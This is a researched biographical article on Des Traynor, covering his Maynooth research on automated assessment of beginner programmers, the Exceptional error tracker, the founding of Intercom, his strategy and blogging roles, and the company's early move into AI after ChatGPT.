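# Des Traynor's career, from a Dublin software consultancy to co-founder and strategist of Intercom

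## Study, research and teaching at Maynooth, 1999 to 2006

Des Traynor is an Irish computer scientist and designer who in 2011 co-founded Intercom, a company that makes software for businesses to talk to their customers. Readers are most likely to know him through Fin, the AI customer service agent that Intercom launched in 2023. Intercom renamed itself Fin in May 2026, and Salesforce bought the company that September. His SXSW London speaker biography, *Des Traynor*, lists him as co-founder and chief strategy officer, in charge of research and development in Dublin and London.

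Traynor started at Maynooth University, west of Dublin, in 1999. The fullest account of his student years is *Straddling Silicon Valley and the Silicon Docks* (Doolin, 2017), a profile in the university's alumni magazine that relies heavily on his own recollections. His schoolmates were going to universities in Dublin, and he told Doolin that going elsewhere gave him a chance to reinvent himself. He also said he chose the computer science and software engineering programme because it was "very, very, very hard".

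Traynor belonged to the Maynooth Information Network Development Society, or MINDS, a student computing club whose members chatted over its servers and worked on projects together. He became friends there with David Barrett, who graduated in the same year and later became one of Intercom's four founders. The dot-com bubble burst while they were students, and Traynor remembered the mood going from whether he would buy a Ferrari to whether he would even get a work placement. He won an Intel scholarship, spent time in San Francisco on a J-1 exchange visa, and in 2003 graduated first in his class across the sciences. A research council scholarship paid for another summer in San Francisco before he returned to Maynooth for a PhD.

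### What the doctorate tried to measure

Traynor studied how to assess beginner programmers. Universities usually call their first programming course CS1, and its exam usually asks students to write short programs, which a lecturer marks by hand. Traynor thought those marks were a poor measure of whether a student could program. In a 2017 podcast interview with the American startup accelerator Y Combinator, he described his PhD as an attempt to measure automatically how good a programmer is. He would show people pieces of code and ask them what the output would be.

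Traynor objected that ordinary marking rewards the parts of a program separately. In the example he gave to Y Combinator, a marker gives three points for a loop (an instruction to repeat steps) and two for an "if" statement (an instruction to act only when a condition holds). Suppose an exam asks for a Java program that prints the numbers from 1 to 20 that divide evenly by 3. A student who has memorised past answers knows that they tend to have a loop with an "if" inside it, and writes one, but uses the division sign instead of the remainder sign. The program therefore checks whether each number divided by 3 equals zero. Because Java drops the fraction when it divides whole numbers, this is true only for 1 and 2, so the program prints those two numbers instead of the multiples of 3.

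The student's answer contains the loop and the "if", so it gets all five points. A competent student could make the same mistake, but would find it by working through the first few numbers on paper. A student who knows only what the answer should look like has no way to find it. Traynor compared this to learning Latin by heart. He gave both Y Combinator and Doolin the same explanation, that template-based marking produces template-based learning.

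When a question asks for a program's output, students can't earn points for appearance. They have to read code that somebody else wrote and say what it does, and a computer can mark their answers.

### The multiple-choice questions

Traynor did the work with J. Paul Gibson, of the same department. They first described it in detail in *Towards the development of a cognitive model of programming* (Traynor and Gibson, 2004), written for a workshop of the Psychology of Programming Interest Group (PPIG), an association of researchers who study how people program. The workshop met in Carlow in April 2004, and PPIG's *September 2004 Newsletter* (2004) lists Traynor's talk in the session on computer science education.

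In that paper, Traynor and Gibson wanted to go beyond improving exams and develop a cognitive model of programming, an account, tested against data, of how students learn it. The model would cover which ideas students learn together, which they need first, and whether, for instance, they understand recursion better before or after loops. *Implementing Cognitive Modelling in CS Education* (Traynor and Gibson, 2004), published the same year, argued that computer science could be among the worst-taught subjects, and that web courses were repeating the failures of the classroom because no such model existed.

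To collect the data, they proposed keeping a profile of each first-year student. Their sample profile rates the student's knowledge of variables, assignment, operators and if/else statements, each on a scale from 1 (no knowledge) to 5 (sufficient knowledge). A single yes or no for "can program" would carry too little information, and a complete record of the student's answers would be too much to compute with. After each question, the software updates the profile based on the question and the answer, then uses it to choose the next question.

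They worked through one question for a student with the profile (5, 5, 3, 2), meaning strong on variables and assignment but shaky on the other two. The code sets a limit of 17 and divides 89 by 9, storing the remainder, 8, as x and the whole-number result, 9, as y. An outer "if" checks that x equals 8 and that y is greater than x. Both are true, so an inner "if" checks whether x plus y is less than the limit, and prints "Hello" if it is and "Goodbye" if it is not. The sum is exactly 17, so the program prints "Goodbye".

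Each wrong choice points to a different mistake:

| Student's choice | What Traynor and Gibson inferred | New profile | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No output | Misunderstands at least one operator | (5, 5, 1, 2) | Teach and test operators again |
| Hello | A near miss, with no clear weakness | (5, 5, 3, 2) | Ask another question to find the problem |
| Goodbye | Correct | (5, 5, 4, 3) | Go on testing until the student knows every concept |
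| Hello Goodbye | Does not understand if/else, because only one branch can run | (5, 5, 1, 2) | Revise if/else fully |
| Goodbye Hello | The same, with the branches also in the wrong order | (5, 5, 0, 2) | Revise if/else and earlier concepts |

A written exam that gives points for a loop and an "if" does not distinguish between these students. But the scheme was only a sketch. In the last two rows, the diagnosis is trouble with if/else, but the score for operators falls, in one case to 0 on a scale that starts at 1, which looks like a slip. Traynor and Gibson said that simple experiments had already shown how hard it was to define a "reasonable adjustment" to a profile. One answer also proves little, since a student can guess, and they expected accurate conclusions only over a series of questions.

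To supply the series, Traynor and Gibson considered writing a large bank of questions by hand. They thought this was feasible for one topic, such as if/else, but less so for all the basic concepts of programming. Students could also memorise a fixed bank. So they were trying to generate the code with genetic programming, in which software makes new programs by altering and recombining existing ones.

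In April 2004 the generator could only alter existing code. It changed the variables and how deeply statements were nested, so the result looked reasonably different but kept much the same syntax tree, the branching diagram of how a program's parts fit together. Traynor and Gibson wanted a generator that took random paths through such a tree and merged branches from different places, to produce very different programs that tested similar concepts. They called the research embryonic. *Synthesis and analysis of automatic assessment methods in CS1: generating intelligent MCQs* (multiple-choice questions) was devoted to this work and appeared the following February at the SIGCSE symposium on computer science education in St. Louis (Traynor and Gibson, 2005).

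### Testing the test

The titles had by now shifted from modelling how students learn to assessing what they know. *Automated Assessment in CS1* (Traynor, Bergin and Gibson, 2006) reports a trial that compared the automated questions with ordinary assessment during the academic year 2004–05. One sample group took both kinds of test four times over the year. The researchers then interviewed students about the generated questions and why their results differed between the two kinds of test. The paper appeared in the peer-reviewed proceedings of a computing education conference held in Hobart, Tasmania, in January 2006.

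Marks on the two kinds of test had a statistically significant positive correlation, but it was strong only for students who did well during the year. This fits Traynor's theory. Students who understand code should do well on both tests, while those who have memorised answers should cope with the class exam but do worse when asked what unfamiliar code prints, so the two marks should differ more among weaker students.

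Chance could produce some of the same pattern. If weaker students guess more, luck affects their multiple-choice marks more, and that alone weakens a correlation. The interviews therefore matter because they connect the gap to memorising. Traynor and colleagues concluded from the study that weaker students were using rote learning to score marks in the class exams. The students took the test on paper, and the researchers also analysed their rough work, called "doodles" in the paper. Rough work can show whether a student traced the code line by line or just picked an answer.

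The strength of the result is hard to judge because the paper's abstract gives neither the number of students nor the size of any correlation. The trial covered one group in one year, and the people who ran it had built the system. The overall correlation is also some evidence in favour of the ordinary exams, because it means they were picking up some of the same ability. Traynor put it more harshly in 2017, when he told Y Combinator that he would tell universities he didn't think a student with 65% could program at all.

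Later research by others bears on whether it is fair to test students on reading code. In 2009 Lister, Fidge and Teague, in *Further Evidence of a Relationship between Explaining, Tracing and Writing Skills*, analysed an end-of-semester exam for beginners learning Python at an Australian university. They took the 146 students who had done well on the most basic questions and compared how well they could trace code with loops (say what it prints) with how well they could write it. Of the 86 who got all three tracing questions right, 65% gave a good answer to the writing question, compared with 11% of the 18 who got one right and none of the four who got none right.

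Students who could not trace code could rarely write it, which supports Traynor's use of tracing to find people who cannot program. But a test made only of "what does this print?" questions would pass a fair number of people who can't yet write much code. About a third of the students with perfect tracing marks still failed to write a good program, and Lister and colleagues cite an earlier study in which tracing marks alone accounted for only 15% of the variation in writing marks. Adding students' ability to explain code in plain English raised that to 46%.

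If the memorising theory is right and students can write by rote code they cannot read, the 2009 exam should include many students who traced code poorly but wrote good answers. It includes about two. The grading guidelines may explain this, because they accepted any working program and forgave only small errors, so a loop and an "if" in the right places would not have been enough for a good mark. If so, the fault Traynor saw lies more in giving points for parts of a program than in asking students to write code.

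### Teaching, and giving up the PhD

According to Doolin, Traynor also lectured at Maynooth "for a while" before he abandoned the doctorate. SXSW London describes him as a former university lecturer in computer science. Neither source names a course or a year, but he probably taught between 2003, when he graduated, and 2006.

Traynor has said that he stopped the PhD because the project bored him and because universities did not like what he was finding. Doolin mentions only the boredom. Traynor told Y Combinator that he got bored "for two reasons", but he clearly explained only one, the universities' reaction. He said that when he told them his hypothesis and asked to study some of their students, the answer was "No thanks."

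Traynor gave both reasons more than a decade afterwards, and he did not name a university that had refused him. His account fits the 2004 plan. He and Gibson had written that the project depended heavily on a network of colleges willing to take part, because a model from one group of students would not generalise. A few refusals could have stalled the project. Despite universities' discomfort, the finding about rote learning passed peer review and was published under his name.

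The date he left is also uncertain. According to Doolin, Traynor put his PhD work aside for a day to attend a Dublin coffee morning for people who worked on the internet, and Traynor told Y Combinator that the event took place around 2006. If both are right, he was still at least nominally a doctoral student when the Hobart paper came out.

In 2005 he and Andrew Page, another Maynooth graduate, built Bigulo outside the university. It was a search engine for Bebo, then a very popular social network, and it faded along with Bebo. Traynor told Doolin that the project gave him a taste for doing "things that actually mattered", which, according to Doolin, led him to start a blog.

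He gave Y Combinator a different account of the blog's origin, saying he started it as an alternative to academic publishing after the universities had turned him down. Both accounts could be true, and in both he wanted readers outside a computer science department. He wrote about design and usability, the study of how easily people can use a product. Eoghan McCabe, who was organising the coffee morning, was one of the people who commented.

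## Contrast, Exceptional and the founding of Intercom, 2006 to 2011

Traynor first met McCabe in person at that coffee morning. McCabe had just finished a computer science degree at Trinity College Dublin. Dublin's web developers were a small crowd in 2006, and it also included Ciaran Lee, another future founder of Intercom. In *Intercom* (Hourican, 2021), an article for Trinity's alumni magazine, Lee remembered ten or twenty people in their twenties renting a hotel room, perhaps hearing a talk, and having a few beers. McCabe added that nobody went to further their career.

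Traynor told Y Combinator that before working with McCabe he took a job at a different consultancy, which he did not name, and that the two kept in touch for a year. Then McCabe emailed to say he was starting something of his own and asked whether Traynor wanted to get involved.

### Joining Contrast

McCabe already had a company when Traynor joined him. According to Intercom's *Eoghan McCabe*, a company biography, he set up Eoghan McCabe Ltd in 2006, just after college. Its first product, FoldSpy, collected data about a website's visitors to help the owner place advertisements better, and was acquired in 2007. That year McCabe met Paul Campbell and David Rice, who joined the company, and it later became Contrast. Traynor joined after them, followed by David Barrett, his friend from Maynooth, and Lee.

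Pigford's notes to a podcast interview, *Eoghan McCabe* (2018), give the same order. Neither source dates Traynor's arrival, but a year after the coffee morning would be about 2007. He was therefore an early member of Contrast, not its founder.

Contrast designed and built software for other companies. Its clients included startups such as Smartling, which makes translation software, and the American bank Wells Fargo. Darragh Curran, an engineer whom Intercom hired in 2012, had worked at Contrast with all four of Intercom's founders, according to Intercom's *Welcoming Darragh Curran* (2012).

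The staff also tried out products of their own, including Qwitter, which told Twitter users when somebody stopped following them. Intercom's biography of McCabe mentions "much controversy" over it without giving the reason. Presumably some people objected because they wanted to unfollow friends without the friends finding out.

Traynor had trained as a computer scientist but made his career in design. He described himself to Y Combinator as a user-experience designer who did usability testing (watching people try to use a product) and interaction design (deciding how a product responds to what people do). Usability testing was fairly close to the PhD he had left. McCabe was mainly a visual designer.

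Traynor told Y Combinator that Contrast was following the example of 37signals, an American web design firm that had built a project-management tool called Basecamp and eventually supported itself with it. Contrast would use client fees to pay wages while it built a product on the side, then eventually move over to the product. McCabe had wanted a business like this since university, where, according to his company biography, he studied every page of 37signals' book on software.

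### Exceptional and the outage emails

The side project was Exceptional, an error tracker for websites built with Ruby on Rails, a popular programming toolkit. When something broke on a customer's website, Exceptional alerted the developers and showed them what had gone wrong and which users were affected.

Croak's *Airbrake Acquired By Exceptional* explains why developers wanted such a tool. Before Croak's firm, thoughtbot, built a similar service called Airbrake, its websites emailed the developers about every error, and the repeats flooded their inboxes. Airbrake grouped similar errors, sent one notice per group, and showed the developer what the code had been doing when it failed.

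Exceptional had thousands of users, but it was often slow and sometimes stopped working. Airbrake had the same problems. Croak wrote that it sometimes received 150,000 requests a minute, and compared running it to being under constant attack. Error trackers are hard to keep running because they are busiest when their customers' websites are failing.

The team therefore had to apologise often, and apologising was hard work. Traynor listed for Y Combinator what it took in 2010 to email the paying customers after an outage:

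1. Log in to PayPal, which handled the subscriptions, and export the whole list.
2. Run the list through a script, written in the programming language Perl, to extract the email addresses.
3. Import the addresses into a mailing service such as Campaign Monitor or MailChimp.
4. Send the apology.
5. Sort through the replies, which came back to the team's own inbox mixed up with automatic responses.

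Clearing the inbox took around two hours, and they had to repeat the whole process every time they wanted to tell their customers something. A list from PayPal would also show only who was paying, not who had been using Exceptional when it went down.

### From a notice to a messenger

The team once put a small message in the bottom right-hand corner of Exceptional to apologise for the previous day's outage, mention that day's changes and point people to a blog post. Traynor said the post got a much better response than email ever had, though he gave no figures. The notice needed no address list, and it reached people while they were using the product and had a reason to care.

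The team then added to it gradually. They let users reply without leaving the product. They wanted to see who had read a message, and this led to a list of the users active at that moment. They also wanted to send messages to selected users or at particular times. With these features, a company could apologise only to the people an outage had affected.

Traynor remembered one user saying he was not much of a fan of Exceptional, but that its chat feature was amazing and perhaps the team should build that instead. They had been thinking the same. According to Doolin, the chat tool soon became more popular than Exceptional.

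Traynor told Y Combinator that such things "did not exist in 2011". That is too strong if he meant each part separately, since companies could already buy live chat and email marketing software. McCabe named both among the older tools that Intercom set out to improve on, in *Interview with Eoghan McCabe, Chairman and Co-founder of Intercom* (2020). The combination was probably newer. VentureBeat (2012) described an early version of Intercom as a single product that combined messaging with analytics, a record of each customer's interactions, and a way to filter customers into groups.

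Contrary Research, which publishes startup profiles, gives another origin for the idea. It says the founders were inspired by a Dublin coffee shop owner who built up his business by getting to know his customers. Traynor did not mention him to Y Combinator, and McCabe also traced Intercom to the poor tools they had used at Exceptional in a 2015 Irish Times interview, *Serial entrepreneur’s expanding his tech success from base in the Valley*. The coffee shop may well have helped the founders explain what they wanted, but the outages account for the software they built.

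### Who bought Exceptional

The founders sold Exceptional to work on the messaging tool. According to many accounts, Rackspace, a Texan company that hosts websites and software, bought it in 2011. Intercom's own blog has helped to spread this version, which appears in McCabe's author note on Intercom (2012), the post announcing the company's first funding.

Rackspace bought Exceptional in March 2013, when it belonged to somebody else. 451 Research's *Rackspace adds error monitoring with Exceptional buy* (2013), dated 28 March, reports that Rackspace bought a company called Exceptional Cloud Services in a deal that had closed the previous Friday. By then the company was in San Francisco and also owned Airbrake and a database service, Redis to Go, according to siliconTAP's *Exceptional Cloud Services Acquired By Rackspace*. Its chief executive was Jonathan Siegel, who had co-founded several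 other software companies.

Traynor distinguished between the two deals, telling Y Combinator that the team sold Exceptional and that it later became part of Rackspace. The longer company biography of McCabe also mentions a sale and then an "eventual acquisition by Rackspace".

Siegel almost certainly bought the founders' old product, Exceptional, in 2011. Only Stacksync's *The Chat Bubble You See Everywhere* states this outright, adding that he reportedly paid more than the market value. That is a software vendor's blog post labelled "Generated by Master Biographer", and a poor source by itself, but better evidence also suggests that Siegel was the buyer. Croak, whose firm sold Airbrake to Exceptional in late 2011, named Siegel as Exceptional's chief strategic officer and wrote that he had created or invested in Intercom. When Intercom announced its first investors in January 2012, Siegel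 was at the top of the list and was also one of its advisers.

The handover of Exceptional must have happened between January 2011 and the end of that year. Traynor said that the new owners used Intercom to send Exceptional's users a last message, introducing themselves and mentioning what the old team was now doing. According to McCabe, nobody wrote any code for Intercom until January 2011, and Siegel's team was buying Airbrake by the end of that year.

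451 Research calls Siegel the founder of Exceptional and gives 2010 as its founding year, which seems inconsistent with a sale in 2011. The description probably refers to the business he ran in San Francisco, not the product the Dublin team had built. It is unclear whether he bought Exceptional himself or through a company he already had.

Nobody has published the sale price. The Irish Times mentioned rumours of a significant sum, while The Currency, an Irish business news site that interviewed McCabe in 2020, reported that the founders had "made a little money". The smaller sum seems more likely, because McCabe told The Currency that he borrowed €2,200 from a bank for his one-way flight to San Francisco and his first lodgings there. That loan would be odd after a large payout, unless he took it before the sale went through.

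### Founding Intercom

After selling Exceptional, the founders had a tool for talking to users but, as Traynor put it, no users. The messages had worked inside their own product, but the founders now had to build the software behind them so that other businesses could add Intercom to their products.

No single source covers the whole founding, and most of the dates come from the founders' memories:

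| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | McCabe works on the idea and pitches it to the others | McCabe, 2020 interview |
| Early January 2011 | The team writes the first code | McCabe, 2020 interview |
| March or April 2011 | The first people use it | McCabe, 2020 interview |
| About 1 July 2011 | Intercom reaches the top of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers | Y Combinator |
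| 15 August 2011 | The founders incorporate the company, in Delaware | Doolin |
| 25 January 2012 | Intercom announces $1 million in seed funding, its first outside investment | Intercom |

The Currency (2023) dates the first code to 2010, a difference of perhaps a few weeks. It also reports that the founders gave themselves six months to see whether they had a business.

McCabe has called the summer of 2011 the public launch, but the January 2012 announcement describes a product that was only then leaving private testing. Readers of Hacker News could find out about Intercom in July 2011, but they probably needed an invitation to use it. Traynor remembered the discussion there as the moment he knew other people had the same problem.

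Intercom recruited its first customers one at a time, with Traynor emailing people every day to show them what it might look like inside their own product. Lee then walked those who were interested through the installation on a Skype call. McCabe recalled asking friends, people in the industry and former consulting clients to try it, so Contrast supplied some of Intercom's first users as well as its team. Intercom charged nothing for the first year, and the money from Exceptional paid the bills.

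McCabe had moved to San Francisco by the time they incorporated, and the other three flew over to sign the papers. They had no investment yet and no guaranteed income. To keep them motivated, he told them the company could be worth $50 million in two or three years. He admitted to The Currency in 2020 that he had not believed it.

The seed round brought in two funds, 500 Startups and Digital Garage, and 14 individual investors, including Twitter co-founder Biz Stone. Doolin gives the amount as €1 million, but the announcement was in dollars. By then, according to the company, 1,500 people at 500 businesses were using Intercom to keep track of more than a million users. McCabe had gone to California to raise the money and stayed there to run the company, although VentureBeat reported at the time that all four founders were living in Ireland.

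All four had studied computing, but they divided the work clearly. McCabe was chief executive and worked on visual design and strategy. Barrett, who had once run his own design agency, built the part of the software that users see, including the messenger in the corner of the screen. Lee, who had been lead engineer at the local web directory Ratemyarea, was chief technology officer and responsible for the rest.

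Traynor's job was harder to define. He worked with McCabe on the company's direction and with Lee and Barrett on what they were building from day to day. He spent the rest of his time talking to users and finding more of them, largely by writing a blog.

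## Changing jobs and writing at Intercom, 2011 to 2022

Traynor told Y Combinator that he tended to go to "wherever the biggest problem that I think I can help with is". In 2011 that problem was finding users. Besides blogging, he ran live online demonstrations at 7 p.m. Dublin time, when it was still morning in California. He also aimed to write ten long personal emails a day and stayed up until 3 a.m. for Skype calls, according to a listener's notes on the Indie Hackers podcast interview *The Path from Minimum Viable Product to $50M a Year*.

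### From product to customer support

Traynor left day-to-day product work when Intercom had about 25 employees. More senior product people had joined by then, and he thought the product was in good shape. Customer support was in poor shape because only one or two people were doing it, so he built a support team with the man who became its director.

An undated biography from Webstock, a New Zealand conference, calls him vice president of customer success, the software industry's term for helping customers get value from a product. Business of Software, another conference, called him head of customer success and lists talks he gave in September 2014 and April 2015, so he probably had the job around then. He still influenced the product by passing on what customers told him.

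He next worked on personnel and recruiting, then took on marketing around late 2015. Intercom was growing quickly. By April 2016 it had raised $116 million and employed about 250 people, as Clancy (2016) reported in *Founders of Slack, Stripe Back Startup Intercom*.

Traynor was Chief Strategy Officer by 6 July 2016, when Startup Grind (2016), a podcast for founders, introduced him by that title. He may have had it earlier, since an undated biography from the conference Startupfest says he held the title while still leading the customer-facing teams. By December 2017 he was also Vice President of Marketing, according to Doolin, and spent a third of his time in San Francisco.

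Traynor's duties varied under the strategy title. In a biography for the Reasons conference, he listed marketing, events, HR, recruitment, product strategy and company values, "and much more that I've forgotten", and asked people not to ask about his regular day. He told Y Combinator that he would move into a weak area, deal with the urgent problems, learn enough to tell good work from bad, and hand over to a specialist.

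He also gave new recruits in Dublin a presentation on what Intercom was doing and why, and then met them individually. He said the fifth person to join a startup learns by sitting with the other four, but the 66th may meet only three people, none of whom has been there a year.

### Learning marketing

He found marketing the hardest job. Intercom had already hired marketers without much success, and he wanted to learn enough to recognise a good one. According to the Indie Hackers notes, he had thought marketing was one team but discovered it was about ten. He asked perhaps 50 heads of marketing how they organised their departments, and each gave a different answer.

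Traynor told Y Combinator that he had made "plenty of mistakes", mostly by misjudging which roles, people and approaches would work, but he gave no particular hire or campaign as an example. Later in the interview, though, he said that he hadn't made that many mistakes, and that hiring senior people had mainly caused him a lot of anxiety. He explained that such hires are hard to judge because a new head of marketing has to recruit people and spend money straight away, while the founder may wait six months to a year to find out whether the strategy was right.

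Traynor also came to distrust spending only on advertising with measurable results. A friend of his ran online advertising for a large sports gambling firm, and did so well that the chief executive gave him the whole marketing budget, including the money for building the brand. The next year, a smaller share of the people who saw the adverts signed up. Traynor blamed the neglected brand. He may be right, but a firm that suddenly buys many more adverts will usually reach less interested people, so the share would probably have fallen anyway.

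Intercom made its biggest practical change after asking new customers what they thought they were buying. Some wanted a help desk and others wanted to send marketing messages, but Intercom was selling everything together, with a long setup that included steps many of them didn't need. It therefore split the software into separate products for these uses. Traynor said Intercom had doubled or tripled the rate at which it won customers, but he credited years of experiments with the sign-up process, so the split may account for only part of the gain.

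### The blog

Traynor was much more comfortable writing the company blog, Inside Intercom, and said he wrote 93 of its first 100 posts. Contrast had used blogging to attract clients. At Intercom he wanted people at startups to read and trust the blog before he tried to sell them anything, so most posts gave advice on problems they already had, such as finding users, raising money or naming a product. He occasionally wrote about something new in Intercom.

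He had experience with only two products, Exceptional and Intercom, and tried not to claim more. If Intercom had gone from no active users to 6,000 in four months, he felt safe writing about how to reach 6,000, but not about running a company with $100 million in revenue. He admitted that other people knew more about branding and product vision, but said they weren't writing the posts.

Traynor explained to Y Combinator how a series of posts could lead a stranger to buy the software. Suppose the owner of a web app wants more users and has never heard of Intercom:

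1. The owner finds a post about growth, which argues that a business grows by looking after its customers, so relationships with them matter.
2. Another post argues that messaging is a good way to build those relationships.
3. A third explains how Intercom thinks a business messenger should work.
4. The owner, now convinced of all this, decides to buy Intercom.

None of the early posts would sell much software by itself. Traynor's rule was that you can't sell somebody a solution "until they've bought the problem". The posts about Intercom's messenger produced the most customers, but he thought writing only those would be a mistake, because earlier posts had prepared the readers.

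A reader could leave at any of these steps. They might accept that relationships matter but decide to telephone customers, or accept that messaging builds relationships but buy a competitor's messenger. Traynor also said that Intercom was not tracking readers from one step to the next very well, and that he had worked out the strategy only in retrospect. By 2017 the blog was Intercom's largest source of website traffic, though not during the first 100 posts. This is good evidence that the blog attracted readers, but much weaker evidence that the sequence turned them into customers.

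People inside the company disagreed about what drove its growth. Collins, a journalist whom Intercom hired from The Irish Times to edit its blog, called the blog "a key component in the success of the company" in Intercom's *Doubling down on content*. McCabe told Clancy that the strength of the technology had attracted customers with little spending on sales and marketing. Both could be right, since a blog written largely by one founder costs little. But by the end of 2017, Traynor saw that many people knew and liked Intercom's writing without connecting it to the software, and he wanted to be more direct about how much money the software could make or save a business.

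### "Product strategy means saying no"

Traynor's best-known piece is *Product strategy means saying no*, an Intercom blog post dated 3 July 2013. He also gave it as a roughly seven-minute talk in Boston, with slides that advanced automatically every 15 seconds. Business of Software says the talk was at its 2013 conference. After the rehearsal he expected it to go badly, but it became his most popular talk and, he said, substantially raised his profile as a speaker.

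Traynor argued that it is easy to turn down bad ideas and that teams fail by accepting too many good ones. A successful product attracts suggestions from customers, colleagues and its own makers, and most of them would help somebody. If the team builds them all, it ends up with a collection of features and no clear product. He went through 12 common arguments for adding a feature:

| Argument for the feature | Traynor's reply |
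|---|---|
| The data looks good | People may just be using something else less. Adding the game Tetris would also raise use |
| It will only take a few minutes | Many bad ideas are quick to build, and small additions bring hidden complexity |
| A customer is about to quit | Building for one customer takes value away from many others |
| We can make it optional | Optional features still clutter the product and blur its purpose |
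| Somebody's relative wants it | One anecdote cannot replace research and experience |
| We have nothing else planned | Engineers with spare time should fix bugs |
| We're allowed to work on what we want | Engineers can build things internally without putting them in the product |
| 713,000 people want it | Most users may still be worse off |
| Competitors have it | They may be testing it, or planning to drop it |
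| Someone else will build it | Customers may not leave, and every product has to stop somewhere |
| The boss wants it | Acceptable only if the boss manages the product and has the time and insight to decide well |
| It could be "the one" | Anyone could make this guess about any unbuilt feature |

His replies are most convincing against arguments that would justify almost anything, such as the last one. His reply about the 713,000 people is weaker. There, Traynor asked whether a feature is valuable, belongs in the product and is something all customers will use. Few features meet the third condition. Support for screen readers would fail it, because most customers don't need a screen reader.

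Readers also told him that a test for accepting features would be more useful than a list of reasons to reject them. He responded with Intercom's *Rarely say yes to feature requests* (2014), which lists ten questions that a feature must pass without exception, including whether it fits the company's vision, whether it will matter in five years, and whether the company can afford to support it if it succeeds. He warned especially about requests that a founder has heard often or recently. In his example, a founder with 4,800 daily users agrees to build something that pleases only three of them, or 0.0625%.

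Vision comes first on the list, and Traynor conceded that nobody can be sure they have judged it correctly. The questions can therefore keep a product consistent but can't help much if the vision is wrong.

Intercom's origin doesn't fit the advice well. Exceptional tracked errors, which had little to do with chat. The case for building a chat tool rested on a good response to one message and enthusiastic comments from users, and the tool did turn out to be "the one". A team applying Traynor's rules strictly might have stopped after the first apology. In his defence, the founders didn't keep two unrelated products in one for long.

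### The book and the speaking tour

In 2017 Traynor, McCabe and Paul Adams, who led product at Intercom, turned the company's writing into a book, *Intercom on Starting Up*. Goodreads lists it as 122 pages long and published on 20 April. According to Intercom, its nine chapters condense more than 600 articles. They cover choosing features, making the first hires, finding the first customers, measuring the business and building a culture. Announcing the book in Intercom's *New book*, Traynor complained that few startup books came from people who had built a business, and told readers they would not agree with all of it. Successful founders know things that commentators don't, but their accounts leave out companies that did the same things and failed.

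The speaking tour grew from an event for 100 people in Intercom's office in 2015. The following year the company planned events in six cities in Europe and Israel and six in the United States, according to Tech.eu (2016). The 2017 tour visited ten cities and drew about 6,000 people. Intercom (2017) announced dates from Berlin in May to Chicago in October, with San Francisco and Dublin to follow, and promised storytelling with no slides and no host. The events team wanted speakers to share mistakes that Intercom had "learned the hard way".

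Doolin saw the tour as Traynor returning to blogging and teaching on a larger scale. Traynor told her that he liked explaining things, "to a detriment sometimes". At Maynooth, though, he had tested whether students understood, and a touring speaker has no such check. The audience also included possible customers, although he told Leveling Up, a marketing podcast, that Intercom did not expect an immediate return from live events.

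### Back to product, and two changes of chief executive

At the end of 2017 Traynor told Y Combinator that growing startups replace generalists, whom he called "Swiss Army Knives", with specialists. He counted himself among the generalists and thought it might be time to go back to product, "an area of actual ability". He seems to have returned within about a year. In Intercom's *What we learned about product and design in 2018* (2019), he led a discussion with Adams and the company's director of product design about running the product organisation. On 30 May 2019 he and Adams started a podcast, *Intercom on Product* (episodes listed on Chartable). In one episode they discussed how regular reviews could help a large research and development group agree on what it was building.

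It is less clear when he began to oversee research and development. An undated Intercom biography describes him as leading both R&D and product strategy. The podcast suggests he was close to the work by 2019, but not that he was in charge of it.

Intercom raised another $125 million in 2018, at a valuation of $1.3 billion. On 1 July 2020 McCabe became chairman and Karen Peacock, the chief operating officer, replaced him as chief executive. Neither McCabe (2020), in *Announcing Intercom's new CEO*, nor Peacock, in her email to staff, announced a new post for Traynor. Two years later the software boom ended and customers began cutting Intercom from their budgets. McCabe told The Currency that Traynor joked that 2021 was "a hell of a drug" and 2022 "a hell of a comedown".

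McCabe returned as chief executive in October 2022 (*Intercom switch sees Eoghan McCabe return to chief executive role*, The Irish Times, 2022). In an email to staff, published as *A note from Eoghan McCabe*, he promised a bet that the company had never been willing to make, "picking a lane and being clear about what we’re not going to do". Intercom would focus on customer support and compete directly with Zendesk, a larger supplier of support software. McCabe wrote that he and Traynor were "so fired up" about the plan. Traynor clearly backed it, but how much of it was his idea is unknown.

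This was close to what Traynor had been advising other companies to do since 2013. Intercom had followed his advice on individual features. He told The Irish Times in late 2017 that the company did not build things on demand to close deals, because a business that does so eventually becomes a consultancy (*Intercom’s simple strategy wins over the big hitters*). But Intercom had not limited whom it sold to. McCabe told The Currency in 2023 that selling to sales, marketing and support teams had been "too much for a relatively tiny company".

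Traynor had helped to take Intercom in that direction. One of his main lessons from marketing was that Intercom should "put our hand up" for every kind of buyer, whether they wanted live chat, a help desk or faster growth. His usual test for a new product was whether it made internet business more personal. He said this would rule out a tool for spamming strangers or an app for streaming football, but the test was broad enough to allow sales, marketing and support products all at once. McCabe criticised the old strategy while justifying a change of course, and he had been chief executive for most of the time Intercom followed it, so he was at least as responsible for it as Traynor.

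## The Fin agent and speaking about AI, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a few weeks after McCabe had returned as chief executive and narrowed Intercom to customer support. The chatbot was built on a large language model, an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. In Pigment's undated interview *Des Traynor (Intercom): How we rebuilt the company for the AI era*, Traynor recalled that he started with simple questions, then asked how to install Intercom in an iPhone app and got an answer in seconds. Intercom's customers paid for software to help their staff answer questions like that.

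Traynor gave his fullest account of the next few days to the software entrepreneur Guy Podjarny in 2024, in Tessl's *Intercom Co-Founder on AI Autonomy, Adapting Dev to LLMs*. On Thursday evening, Fergal Reid, who led Intercom's AI work, sent him examples that convinced him ChatGPT was important. Traynor talked to McCabe on Friday and through the weekend. McCabe was keen to go ahead, and work started on Monday.

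His other interviews differ on some details. In Slice of Technology's *AI-Driven Customer Support*, also from 2024, the message about ChatGPT came from "Kieron", a co-founder, presumably Ciaran Lee. Both men may have written to him. In *How Intercom Rebuilt Itself for the AI Era*, a 2025 write-up of a podcast, he said the first features came out four weeks later. He told Podjarny it took about seven weeks, which fits better with a January release. He also said on the 2025 podcast that Intercom was the first company to put OpenAI's GPT models into subscription business software, which is doubtful because other companies were already selling writing tools built on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model.

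In a 2023 joint interview with Traynor, *Eoghan McCabe & Des Traynor, CEO and CSO of Intercom*, McCabe told Asplund that the AI work had started "from the bottom-up", in a machine learning team that Intercom had employed for six years. He remembered Traynor texting him one weekend to say that the team had built an amazing bot. This could have been a later weekend, since Traynor remembered discussing ChatGPT itself.

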